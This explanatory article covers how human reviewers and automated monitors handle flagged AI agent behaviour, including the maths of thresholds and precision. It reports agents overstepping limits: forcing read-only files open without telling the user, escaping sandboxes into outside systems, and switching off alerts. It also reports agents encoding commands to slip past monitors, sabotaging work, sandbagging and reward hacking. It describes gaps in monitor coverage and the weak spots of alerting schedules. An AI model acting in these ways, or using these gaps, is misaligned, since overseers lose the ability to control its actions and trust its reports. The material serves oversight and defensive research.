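# Decision-support tools for human reviewers of flagged AI behaviour

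## What reviewers of flagged AI behaviour do

Decision-support tools for reviewers of flagged AI behaviour are software that helps people judge whether an AI system has done something harmful, made a mistake or kept within its permissions. These tools exist because AI systems that plan and act over many steps produce far more activity than people can read. Developers therefore use other software to search the records for events that may matter, and people review what it finds.

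A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software in a developer's own files. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested how three AI models act as coding agents when a developer requests a change to a file, but the edit fails because the file is read-only. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway, and had another AI model play the user and the computer from that point. An AI judge read the transcripts and found that the agent tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. When a written project rule prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions, the count fell to zero for two of the models and to 13 for the third.

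These figures don't show how often agents do such things in ordinary work, because the researchers steered every session towards a locked file that the task needed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI developer's account of a safeguard on its coding agent, describes a similar case outside a simulation, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials without asking.

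One of Lim and Neo's sessions shows why a person might struggle to reach a verdict. After its first edit failed, the agent checked the file's settings, wrote that it would restore write permission, and was refused again. It then found another lock on the file, removed it, and made the edit. It continued for about sixty more messages without telling the user that it had removed the lock. It described each step as routine repair, so a user skimming the record would see an agent fixing a file.

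Suppose software picks out this session and a person opens it. The coding agent is the *monitored system*, the AI system under review. The *monitor* is the software, often itself an AI model, that scans the agent's activity for signs of trouble. It raises a *flag*, which means only that the event may need human attention. The *reviewer* is the person who works out what happened and what to do about it. The *support tool* covers everything between the flag and the reviewer's verdict, such as the ranking of cases, summaries, displays of evidence and recommendations. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the same division of labour inside AI companies, where monitors flag transcripts and human reviewers judge them and choose a response.

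The reviewer of the locked file can choose from several verdicts. If the agent overrode a restriction that somebody had set on purpose, it committed a breach. If it took the lock for a faulty setting, it made a mistake. Lim and Neo raise this possibility, so they reran the sessions with a written rule. If the user had agreed to the unlocking somewhere in the conversation, the work was permitted.

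### The four tasks of review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide on a response, intervene, and then watch what their intervention does. The work of someone who receives flags divides slightly differently, into noticing that something happened, interpreting it, deciding what to do and intervening.

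A monitor does much of the noticing for reviewers. They see only the sessions it flags, unless they also read some unflagged ones. When a flagged session is long, reviewers still have to find the few lines, among many messages, where the lock was removed. A tool can help by taking them straight to those lines.

Interpreting flagged behaviour is harder to delegate. Lim and Neo gave their AI judge a written procedure that a human reviewer could use equally well. The judge first establishes that a protection existed and what instructions the agent had about it. It then looks for any act that made the protected content writable or changed it by another route. Finally, it rules out acts that the user authorised or that were legitimate work. Checking the file's settings to learn why an edit failed counts as diagnosis. Reporting the block and waiting is the behaviour the researchers hoped to see,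 and editing the file after the user has knowingly unlocked it is legitimate work. An earlier "go ahead" from the user does not authorise the agent to unlock the file, because the user did not yet know about any lock.

Disclosing a workaround afterwards does not clear the agent either. In one episode in *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent works around a denied edit to a locked file, then reports both the denial and the workaround. This is still circumvention by Lim and Neo's standard, although they treat silence about an unlocking as a sign of more flagrant conduct.

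Automated checks tend to fail at judging whether the user authorised an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own automated check, the check correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising it. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the user said, and when, at least as much as what the agent did.

The reviewer may also want to know why the agent overstepped. Anthropic lists four reasons: the agent was overeager in pursuing the user's goal, it misunderstood what its action would affect, somebody had planted instructions in material it read, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. Blocking the action works for all four, as Anthropic points out, but the follow-up differs. Planted instructions require a search for the page or file that held them, whereas an honest mistake may require clearer permissions.

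Reviewers cannot always reach a verdict. A human annotator checked ten of the locked-file transcripts without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, agreed with the judge on eight, and marked the other two "can't tell" because the transcript had too little evidence. The judge had a separate label, "tough call", for cases where the arguments for and against a breach were about equally strong. The difference matters for tool design because more records may resolve a "can't tell", while a "tough call" probably needs a clearer rule or a more senior person. Ten transcripts and one annotator are far too few to estimate how common either is.

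In the same check, the annotator and the judge disagreed on three of ten cases for a different behaviour, editing files when the user has only asked a question. The annotator had allowed edits to comments and documents, but any edit counted under the written standard. Lim and Neo attribute this to the annotator misreading the standard. Two reviewers on the same team could just as easily disagree in this way.

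When reviewers decide a case, they choose a verdict, a level of seriousness and a response. Lim and Neo distinguish how flagrant the conduct was from how much it affected. An agent that breaks through several locks to change a draft on one person's machine acts flagrantly but with little consequence, while a single careless unlocking that ends in released software may be less flagrant but more consequential. A tool can supply guidelines for the decision, estimate the consequences or propose the verdict itself.

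Intervening can mean stopping the run, undoing the edit, restoring the lock, withdrawing the agent's access or reporting the pattern to the people who train the model. Software can do several of these alone. A person needs the authority and skill to intervene and a workable action available, and Gaube and colleagues treat these as conditions for successful oversight. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

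### Live review and review after the event

In *live review*, the action is still pending or the run is still in progress. The reviewer of the locked file would see a request before the agent altered the protection, and could refuse it while the file was intact. However, the reviewer does not yet know what the agent will do next or whether it will tell the user, and the agent sits idle until the reviewer answers. Monitoring can provide somewhat more context. OpenAI describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole course of action so far, and can pause the session and alert the user.

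*Review after the event* works from the finished record. The reviewer can now see that sixty messages went by with no mention of the lock, but the edit has already happened, so only repair and prevention remain. Reviewers can also compare many sessions and find that one model keeps treating locks as faults, a pattern that no single permission request would reveal. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, which leads to redesign or retraining. They add that real-time oversight may not be feasible where many AI agents interact.

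### Three kinds of help

A support tool can simply show the reviewer what happened and leave the conclusion to them. For the locked file, such an *evidence display* would list in order the user's request, the refused edit, any rule about the file that the agent had received, each action on the protection, the edit that went through and every message from the user relevant to the lock. The designer still has to choose what to include. The agent's own commentary is hard to decide on because it may reveal a misunderstanding, but in the session above it also made the removal of a safeguard look like maintenance. Anthropic withholds such commentary from its automated check so that the agent's arguments cannot lead to a bad decision.

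A *recommendation* proposes a verdict or a response, such as "probable breach, undo the edit and restore the lock". The output of Lim and Neo's judge would become a recommendation if a tool showed it to a reviewer, who could then use the "tough call" label to decide how firmly to take it. The reviewer can still disagree, at least formally.

With *automated action*, the tool responds before any person decides. It might block the agent's attempt on the lock or freeze the session. Anthropic's check blocks a risky action, lets the agent look for a safer route, and brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. That person reviews what the agent attempted and how the software responded.

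A single tool might freeze the run, recommend a verdict and show the record underneath. A reviewer who reads only the top line gets just the recommendation.

### Terms for judging monitors and reviewers

The *base rate* is the share of all events that are truly harmful. If two coding sessions in every thousand contain a real breach, the base rate is 0.2%.

The *hit rate* is the share of harmful events that a monitor or a person catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, which may have made them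 less careful.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that a monitor flags or a reviewer judges harmful. In a separate evaluation on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, Anthropic found that its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

*Precision* is the share of flagged events that are harmful. If a reviewer opens twenty flags and finds three breaches, the precision of those flags is 15%. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that are flagged. When harm is rare, a monitor can have a low false-alarm rate and still send reviewers mostly harmless cases.

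*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or to overlook what it omits despite evidence available elsewhere. A reviewer shows this bias by accepting the label "authorised" when the user plainly gave approval before anyone knew of the lock. A reviewer also shows it by missing the unlocking because the tool's summary left it out, although the full record was one click away.

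An *override* is a reviewer's decision to reject or reverse what an automated system decided or recommended. For example, if the tool freezes the session and the reviewer restarts the agent after finding that the file's owner had unlocked the file for this task, the restart is an override. Overrides can be wrong, so a high number of them does not by itself show good oversight.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, from response bias, the readiness to say "harmful" on a given amount of evidence. A tool can change either. A timeline that shows the refusal beside the later edit may make breaches easier to recognise, while a red banner on every case may only make the reviewer quicker to call every case harmful.

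People are sometimes right to accept an alert more readily. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that an event is more likely to be real after an alert from a reliable system, so a person should need less further evidence to accept it. But a change in how readily someone accepts or rejects something can be mistaken for a change in how well they tell sound work from faulty work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates the two in its hypotheses about language models that oversee other systems' work. A longer account of the steps behind a recommendation might make errors harder to detect, or it might make the overseer more willing to reject all work, whether sound or faulty.

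### What is in dispute

A monitor that picks out events for review saves people from reading thousands of dull sessions, but it also determines which sessions they will never read. Whether reviewers then catch more harm depends on what the monitor selects and on how they behave after dozens of flags in a day.

People also disagree about how much the tool should do. A tool that displays information without giving a verdict leaves the judgement to the reviewer, but every case takes longer. A tool that recommends a verdict is faster but invites automation bias. A tool that blocks actions automatically can prevent harm that a person would have reached too late, but it may also halt permitted work.

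The task may also change when the reviewer is checking a decision. Suppose the agent's job had been to rule on which colleagues may edit the locked file, and it granted access to one of them. The reviewer would have no refused edit to find in the record, and would have to judge the ruling with the system's answer already on the screen. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), considers human involvement in overseeing automated decisions effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A reviewer would fail that test by approving every ruling when some are harmful, or by overturning good ones.

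## How AI developers route flagged behaviour to people

AI companies use coding agents themselves, so the session with the locked file could have taken place at the company that built the agent. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it handles such sessions in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the developer or the user intended. OpenAI had its model GPT-5.4 Thinking read its employees' coding sessions. The model received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's commands and *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

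The monitor graded what it found by severity, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one in every 10,000 runs, and none at the highest level. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from bespoke or local setups. The number of alerts doesn't show how many of them reviewers upheld, or how many breaches the monitor failed to flag in the traffic it covered.

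Some of the agents encoded their commands in a way that got round monitors. Others called further copies of themselves to get round a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal, but it found no sabotage. In one case, an agent that had received the same question about the time hundreds of times began replying with its own instructions, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user. A reviewer could also interpret it as an attempt to make the questions stop, and the record alone may not show which interpretation is right.

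People at OpenAI were reviewing these sessions afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. It points out that a monitor's score can arrive after colleagues have reviewed an agent's code, or even merged it into the shared codebase. A reviewer who opens the locked-file case half an hour late may therefore have to find out where the edit has gone, as well as decide whether it was a breach.

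### OpenAI's staged system

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI (2026) reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations, so no reviewer could have received a flag. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to training runs, evaluations and more of its internal work. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the new system.

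Four automated stages come before the human responder. The early stages handle a lot of activity with little computing power, while the later ones use more on fewer cases. NDTV Profit and Diario TI describe what each stage does.

| Stage | What it examines | What it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Whether the activity deserves a closer look |
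| Reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Whether there are signs of deception, unauthorised action or manipulation of an evaluation |
| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history, and the results of code that the investigator runs itself | What happened, and whether it calls for intervention or further study |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs, other system records and past incidents | Whether to alert a person |

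Internal coding sessions and the training of the most advanced models bypass the probes and go to the reviewing model. It checks them each time the agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Nobody can hear of a problem before one of these checks. If the sixty messages after the file was unlocked all belonged to one turn, the reviewing model might not read any of them until the agent had finished.

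OpenAI uses two kinds of investigating agent. A security investigator looks for incidents where someone may have to step in, such as an escape from a sandbox or unauthorised access to a system. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. OpenAI compares the alignment reports across cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. The locked file would probably be more relevant to the alignment investigator, since one forced edit is unlikely to need urgent intervention.

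By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that OpenAI does not routinely send cases from external use to its own reviewers, although its software can stop a customer's conversation.

### Who receives an alert, and when

OpenAI sends high-priority security alerts to members of its security and training teams, usually within 15 minutes of the first alert. Diario TI reports that false alarms make it impractical to send such alerts around the clock for every kind of work. Only the training of the most advanced models can trigger them at any hour. OpenAI sends alerts about other activity only during working hours, and has turned them off for internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

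In March, OpenAI was sending serious coding cases to a person within 30 minutes. With alerts for Codex turned off, reviewers can still work through these cases in a queue, but no one is interrupted when a new one arrives. Reviewers might then not find the edit to the locked file until the software has been released, whereas an alert could have let someone restore the lock the same afternoon.

A responder who picks up an alert can read the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the incident. Some critical alerts automatically pause the agent's work while the responder investigates. OpenAI is also developing a safeguard that would pause the work if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

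OpenAI has built a separate system, Control Room, for stopping research jobs, and announced it on its *Safety* news page on 9 November 2026. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, describes how it works. Each job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get Control Room's approval before it returns an answer. After somebody orders a job to stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. A monitor can give the same order. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it recovers. OpenAI applied this rule first to research on its most advanced models. Faster stopping would now save little time, because detection and alerting take minutes and most of the delay comes before anyone decides to stop the job.

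Staff also use the same flags for slower decisions. In December 2026 OpenAI said that it tracks the flags throughout a training run and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI has published timings from two tests of the October system. In the first, it replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents from the Hugging Face incident with the current monitors switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after first leaving the sandbox. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents before they reached any outside service, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

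The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI strengthened the monitors after it knew how the incident had unfolded, which makes the replay an easier test than a new kind of escape would be. The replay also measures only the time to an alert, not how long responders would have taken to open the alert, believe it and stop the agents.

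OpenAI's alerting hours matter because the July incident began in an evaluation. If staff receive alerts about evaluations only during working hours, they would see an alert raised on a Tuesday evening the next morning, with plenty of the 30 hours left. They would not see one raised on a Friday evening until Monday, and by then the agents could have reached Hugging Face unless software had paused them first.

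The second test was a real event in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection to it. The connection went through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October.

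The September case is better evidence than the replay, because a responder opened a real alert and the company acted on it. But it is a single case, from the only kind of work for which OpenAI alerts people at any hour. A reviewer of internal coding sessions would not have received the same alert. A successful detection also does not show how many escapes the monitors missed.

### Anthropic's weekly reading

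Published figures suggest a slower routine at Anthropic. Help Net Security reports that people there review about thirty summaries a week, after several layers of automated filtering. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a later company document, gives about 50 *trajectories* (records of an agent's run) a week. The people who review them are AI control researchers, who study how to keep AI systems in check even if those systems work against their developers. A summary may take a minute to read and a trajectory an hour, so it is hard to tell from these figures how the workload has changed.

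Filtering removes nearly everything the first monitor flags. The newsletter SavvyMonk reports that a monitor at Anthropic was flagging roughly 10,000 code edits and commands a week. If that number and the thirty summaries describe the same process, reviewers were reading about three summaries for every thousand flags. Without filtering, reviewing 10,000 flags a week at five minutes each would keep more than twenty people busy full time.

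Anthropic also leaves some activity unread by any monitor. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor reads all the output from common agent tools in which the model reasons at length. Another reads the request and the response, and checks a quarter of the consequential actions that common coding agents take. It reads only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. The locked-file session would have a fair chance of being read if it ran in a common coding tool, and very little chance in an unusual one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August 2026, describes extending this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

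Anthropic has described in more detail what its reviewers receive for a related task, detecting customers who misuse its models. An AI model summarises each interaction, then combines the summaries, usually those of a single user, into a report on the overall pattern. The report cites particular interactions so that reviewers can open them and check the model's conclusions.

Developers then decide which of the reviewers' findings get staff time. Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem, and gives the example of a task force on *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task properly. It is less likely to investigate a failure that is rare and has no clear path to catastrophe. By that standard, Anthropic would probably do little about one unlocked file, but a series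 of them might lead it to change how it trains the next model.

Weekly reading suits the search for such patterns but would be a poor way to detect an escape in progress, although Anthropic has separate security monitoring. GovAI knew of published information about offline monitoring only from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had no comparable account of what reviewers at Google DeepMind read.

### What software has judged before a person looks

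Suppose the locked-file session goes through OpenAI's system and reaches a human reviewer. The reviewing model has already judged that the agent may have acted without permission. The investigating agent has worked out a sequence of events, decided which parts of a long history matter, and assessed how serious the case is. A comparison with system records may have made the case look more or less urgent. At Anthropic, a second automated stage would have decided that the flag was not a false alarm. Several of these steps depend on whether the user authorised the unlocking, the question Anthropic's check on pending actions most often got wrong.

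A reviewer who distrusts the reconstruction can go back to the full record, if there is time and the tool allows it. Wrongly dismissed cases are a bigger problem because they never reach the reviewer. To catch them at the first stage, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to the reviewing model, rather than to a person. This can reveal the probes' mistakes, but if the reviewing model tends to dismiss cases in which an agent blames a faulty lock, it will also dismiss them in the sample. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among its checks, and these could catch such errors if people read some of the dismissed cases.

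The monitor's judgements can also go out of date. Help Net Security explains that when a company adopts a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until someone updates them. Alerts can also fail to arrive for simpler reasons. For example, an agent at OpenAI switched off security alerts after misreading a user's instruction about Slack messages.

### What the companies do not disclose

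Both companies test their monitors with *synthetic attacks*, transcripts they construct to show the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts get through the later filters to a person. For example, if a monitor flagged 90 of 100 attacks and the filters discarded half of those, reviewers would see 45, but the published figure would still be 90%.

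OpenAI reported in March that its monitor had flagged every case that employees had noticed independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI has since tested its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October account gives no numerical detection rates. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, tested the version in use until 21 July and found several ways in which agents' activity could escape review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

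Even less is public about the reviewers. GovAI asks companies to publish the reviewers' hit rate, which is the share of synthetic attacks they escalate out of those that reach them. To measure the reviewers' false-alarm rate, a company would also have to mix in harmless cases that look suspicious. Anthropic says it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expects them to catch blatant misbehaviour but says they may miss subtler forms that leave no conclusive evidence.

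Reviewers need to know who has the authority to act on their verdicts, for example by removing an agent's access, but this is also unclear. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers examined public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Somebody may well have that power without the company disclosing it, as somebody at OpenAI evidently did in September. The researchers did find a named role that can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw the approval.

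## Choosing what to flag when harmful behaviour is rare

A monitor has to pick out a session before anyone can act on a verdict about it. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 20 are harmful, a base rate of 0.02%. These figures are invented, but such rarity is plausible because OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts in at most one coding run in 10,000.

If 20 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 18 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who opened a flagged session at random would have about a 1.8% chance of finding harm.

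Bayes' rule gives the precision for any set of rates. Write *p* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Harmful flagged sessions make up *pH* of all sessions, and harmless flagged ones make up (1 − *p*)*F*, so

precision = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

In the example, the precision is 0.00018 / (0.00018 + 0.009998), or 1.8%. A perfect hit rate would raise it only to 2.0%, because nearly all the flags come from harmless sessions. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the precision to 15%.

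If a second automated stage keeps 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones, about 16 harmful and 50 harmless sessions remain, a precision of 24%. At five minutes a case, reviewing these 66 cases takes five and a half hours a day instead of 85. If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful cases they see, they catch about 13 of the original 20, or 65%. Of the other seven, the monitor misses two, the second stage discards two, and the reviewers fail to recognise three.

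The same monitor would have much higher precision where harm is more common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. She found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of them, and of overstating success in a similar share. At a base rate of 2%, the monitor's precision would be 65% before any second stage. Rates can be even higher in tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs on cybersecurity tasks. At a base rate of 10%, the precision would be 91%. A monitor's precision in a test is therefore a poor guide to the queue reviewers will face in ordinary work.

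### Setting the threshold

Many monitors produce a score, and the company sets the threshold at which a session is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, measures sensitivity and response bias separately. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that the same measures apply to a machine, a person or both working together.

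The two measures use a function *z*, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.01) is −2.33. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and at a *d′* of zero the monitor flags harmful and harmless sessions equally often. The value of *c* is positive when the monitor is biased against flagging and negative when it is biased towards it. The example's monitor has a *d′* of 3.61 and a *c* of 0.52, so it discriminates very well and is slightly biased against flagging.

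Human reviewers can do much worse. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had an expert carry out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then sabotage new attempts at the same questions. In 104 audits, people with AI help and 90 minutes of working time estimated the probability that an attempt had been sabotaged. If estimates of 54% or more count as flags, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged attempts and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. At a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% and wrongly flagged 73%. By the formulas above, *d′* is only 0.52 at the higher threshold and 0.30 at the lower one, while *c* falls from 0.24 to −0.76, so the lower threshold caught more sabotage mainly because it flagged most of the attempts.

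The best place for a threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Flagging a session is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring it exceeds the expected cost of a needless flag. That happens when

probability of harm > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The rule can also be written in terms of the evidence. A session deserves a flag if its evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful session as from a harmless one, where

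β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

When harm is rare, (1 − *p*)/*p* is large (4,999 in the example), so the evidence has to be strong unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If scores for harmful and harmless sessions both follow bell curves of the same width, the best *c* is the natural logarithm of β divided by *d′*. By this formula, the example's threshold is right if a miss is about 760 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes five minutes of someone's time, a miss would have to be as bad as losing about 63 hours. A company that thinks a missed breach is worse than that should lower the threshold.

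### When a person checks the flags

This calculation assumes the monitor works alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed aircraft flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor alerts a person who then judges the situation. The person also has a *d′* and a threshold, and the hits and false alarms that matter are those the monitor and person produce together. The best threshold for the monitor alone is therefore generally not the best for the two combined.

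Human review makes most false alarms less disruptive, which favours a lower threshold for flagging. If every flag stopped an agent automatically, each false alarm would interrupt permitted work, whereas a reviewer can dismiss most of them in a few minutes. But every additional flag takes time and attention that the reviewer could have spent on another case, which favours a higher threshold.

The table shows the example's monitor at different thresholds, with its *d′* held at 3.61. For simplicity, the second stage still keeps 90% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones, though in practice these rates would probably change with the mix of flags it received. The last column gives the hit rate reviewers need to catch the same 13 sessions.

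| Monitor's hit rate | Monitor's false-alarm rate | Cases for reviewers | Precision of those cases | Hit rate reviewers need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.28% | 29 | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 1% | 66 | 24% | 80% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 141 | 12% | 76% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the bottom row more than doubles the reviewers' cases but adds only one harmful session. If the extra load reduces their hit rate from 80% to 75%, they catch fewer harmful sessions than before. Whether that happens depends on how reviewers respond to a stream of mostly false alarms, so a company can't find the best threshold by testing the monitor alone.

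The 80% figure may be too high. If the example's reviewers performed like Shenoy and colleagues' auditors at the 54% threshold, they would catch about eight of the 20 harmful sessions and wrongly judge about 15 harmless ones to be harmful. But sabotaged research is much harder to recognise than a forced edit to a locked file, and the auditors had been told to expect sabotage half the time. Even so, reviewing 66 cases a day at 90 minutes each would take 99 hours.

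### What AI monitors achieved in 2026

The monitor in the example, with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. *hacktrace* (2026) compared detectors of shortcuts that AI models take when writing code. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught between 68% and 98% of the shortcuts. One detector caught 92% overall but only 71% in tasks where the model could edit its own tests, so a detector's overall hit rate can overstate how well it works on a particular kind of task.

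Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, gave five AI models agent logs released by METR (2025), which human reviewers had labelled and which include runs confirmed as benign. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. Most sandbagging cases came from models that had been told to underperform, with the instruction later edited out of their reasoning. Spontaneous sandbagging may be harder or easier to spot.

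This appears to be the study behind a November news item, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, which reports a hit rate of about 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That would be a precision of 40%, well above the 24% that the example reaches after two stages. Combined with a false-alarm rate of 5%, these figures imply that about 3% of the logs contained reward hacking. In the example's 100,000 sessions, only 0.02% of which are harmful, a monitor with the same hit and false-alarm rates would flag about 5,000 harmless sessions along with all or nearly all of the 20 harmful ones, a precision of 0.4%.

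Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors can't yet feasibly catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but could be extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Estimating is easier because individual errors are tolerable as long as the error rate is known and the total is corrected for it.

Those error rates can vary widely with the cases tested. Anthropic explains that the check on its coding agent works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no, and the model reasons at length only about actions that the filter flags. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harder test, whose tasks placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.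 In that test, the check missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions, or 81%, and blocked 20% of the permitted ones. A company with many ambiguous permissions should expect results closer to those of the harder test.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) shows the same instability in a lightweight first stage that decides when to call an AI model for a full audit. In two simulated systems, this stage cut use of the model by 82% and 86% without losing any attacks. However, one of its rules, which adds up suspicion over a session, contributed eight detections and one false alarm in one set of tasks, but two detections and five false alarms in another.

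Monitors also fail when they refuse to read a log. In that study, the model provider's safety filter rejected 4.3% of requests when the first stage was in place and 1.3% when the model audited everything. The word "silently" apparently caused at least one refusal, since removing it prevented the refusal and replacing the audit instructions with neutral ones did not. Two of the newest models that Hall and Thompson tried refused to assess the logs at all. If the software treats a refusal as "no problem found", the session disappears from the queue.

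### Cheating and honest failure

Harmless sessions are most likely to cause false alarms when something went wrong in them. An agent that leaves a mess behind after failing to edit a locked file may look much like one that broke the lock. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a test around this problem. An agent had to match orders with delivery records and could see a score for the share of orders it had marked complete. It could inflate the score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence. Ordinary mistakes could also give it an undeserved score. Kezendirane replayed every session to check whether the agent had used a forbidden method and whether undoing it lowered the score.

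The main comparison had 14 attempts at cheating and 35 honest failures. With one set of instructions, a small AI monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another, it flagged no honest failures but caught only four attempts. Rewriting the instructions had mostly moved the monitor's threshold for flagging. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure when given the same inputs. A simple check with two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts and also flagged one honest failure. It caught every attempt because its rules described exactly the two known ways to cheat.

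If a tenth of the 100,000 sessions ended in honest failure, the small monitor at its more sensitive setting would raise about 5,700 false alarms from those sessions alone. The more capable monitor would raise about 290, though this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one error in 35. In a later study with many more successful sessions, the small monitor flagged 35% of the honest successes as well as 48% of the honest failures.

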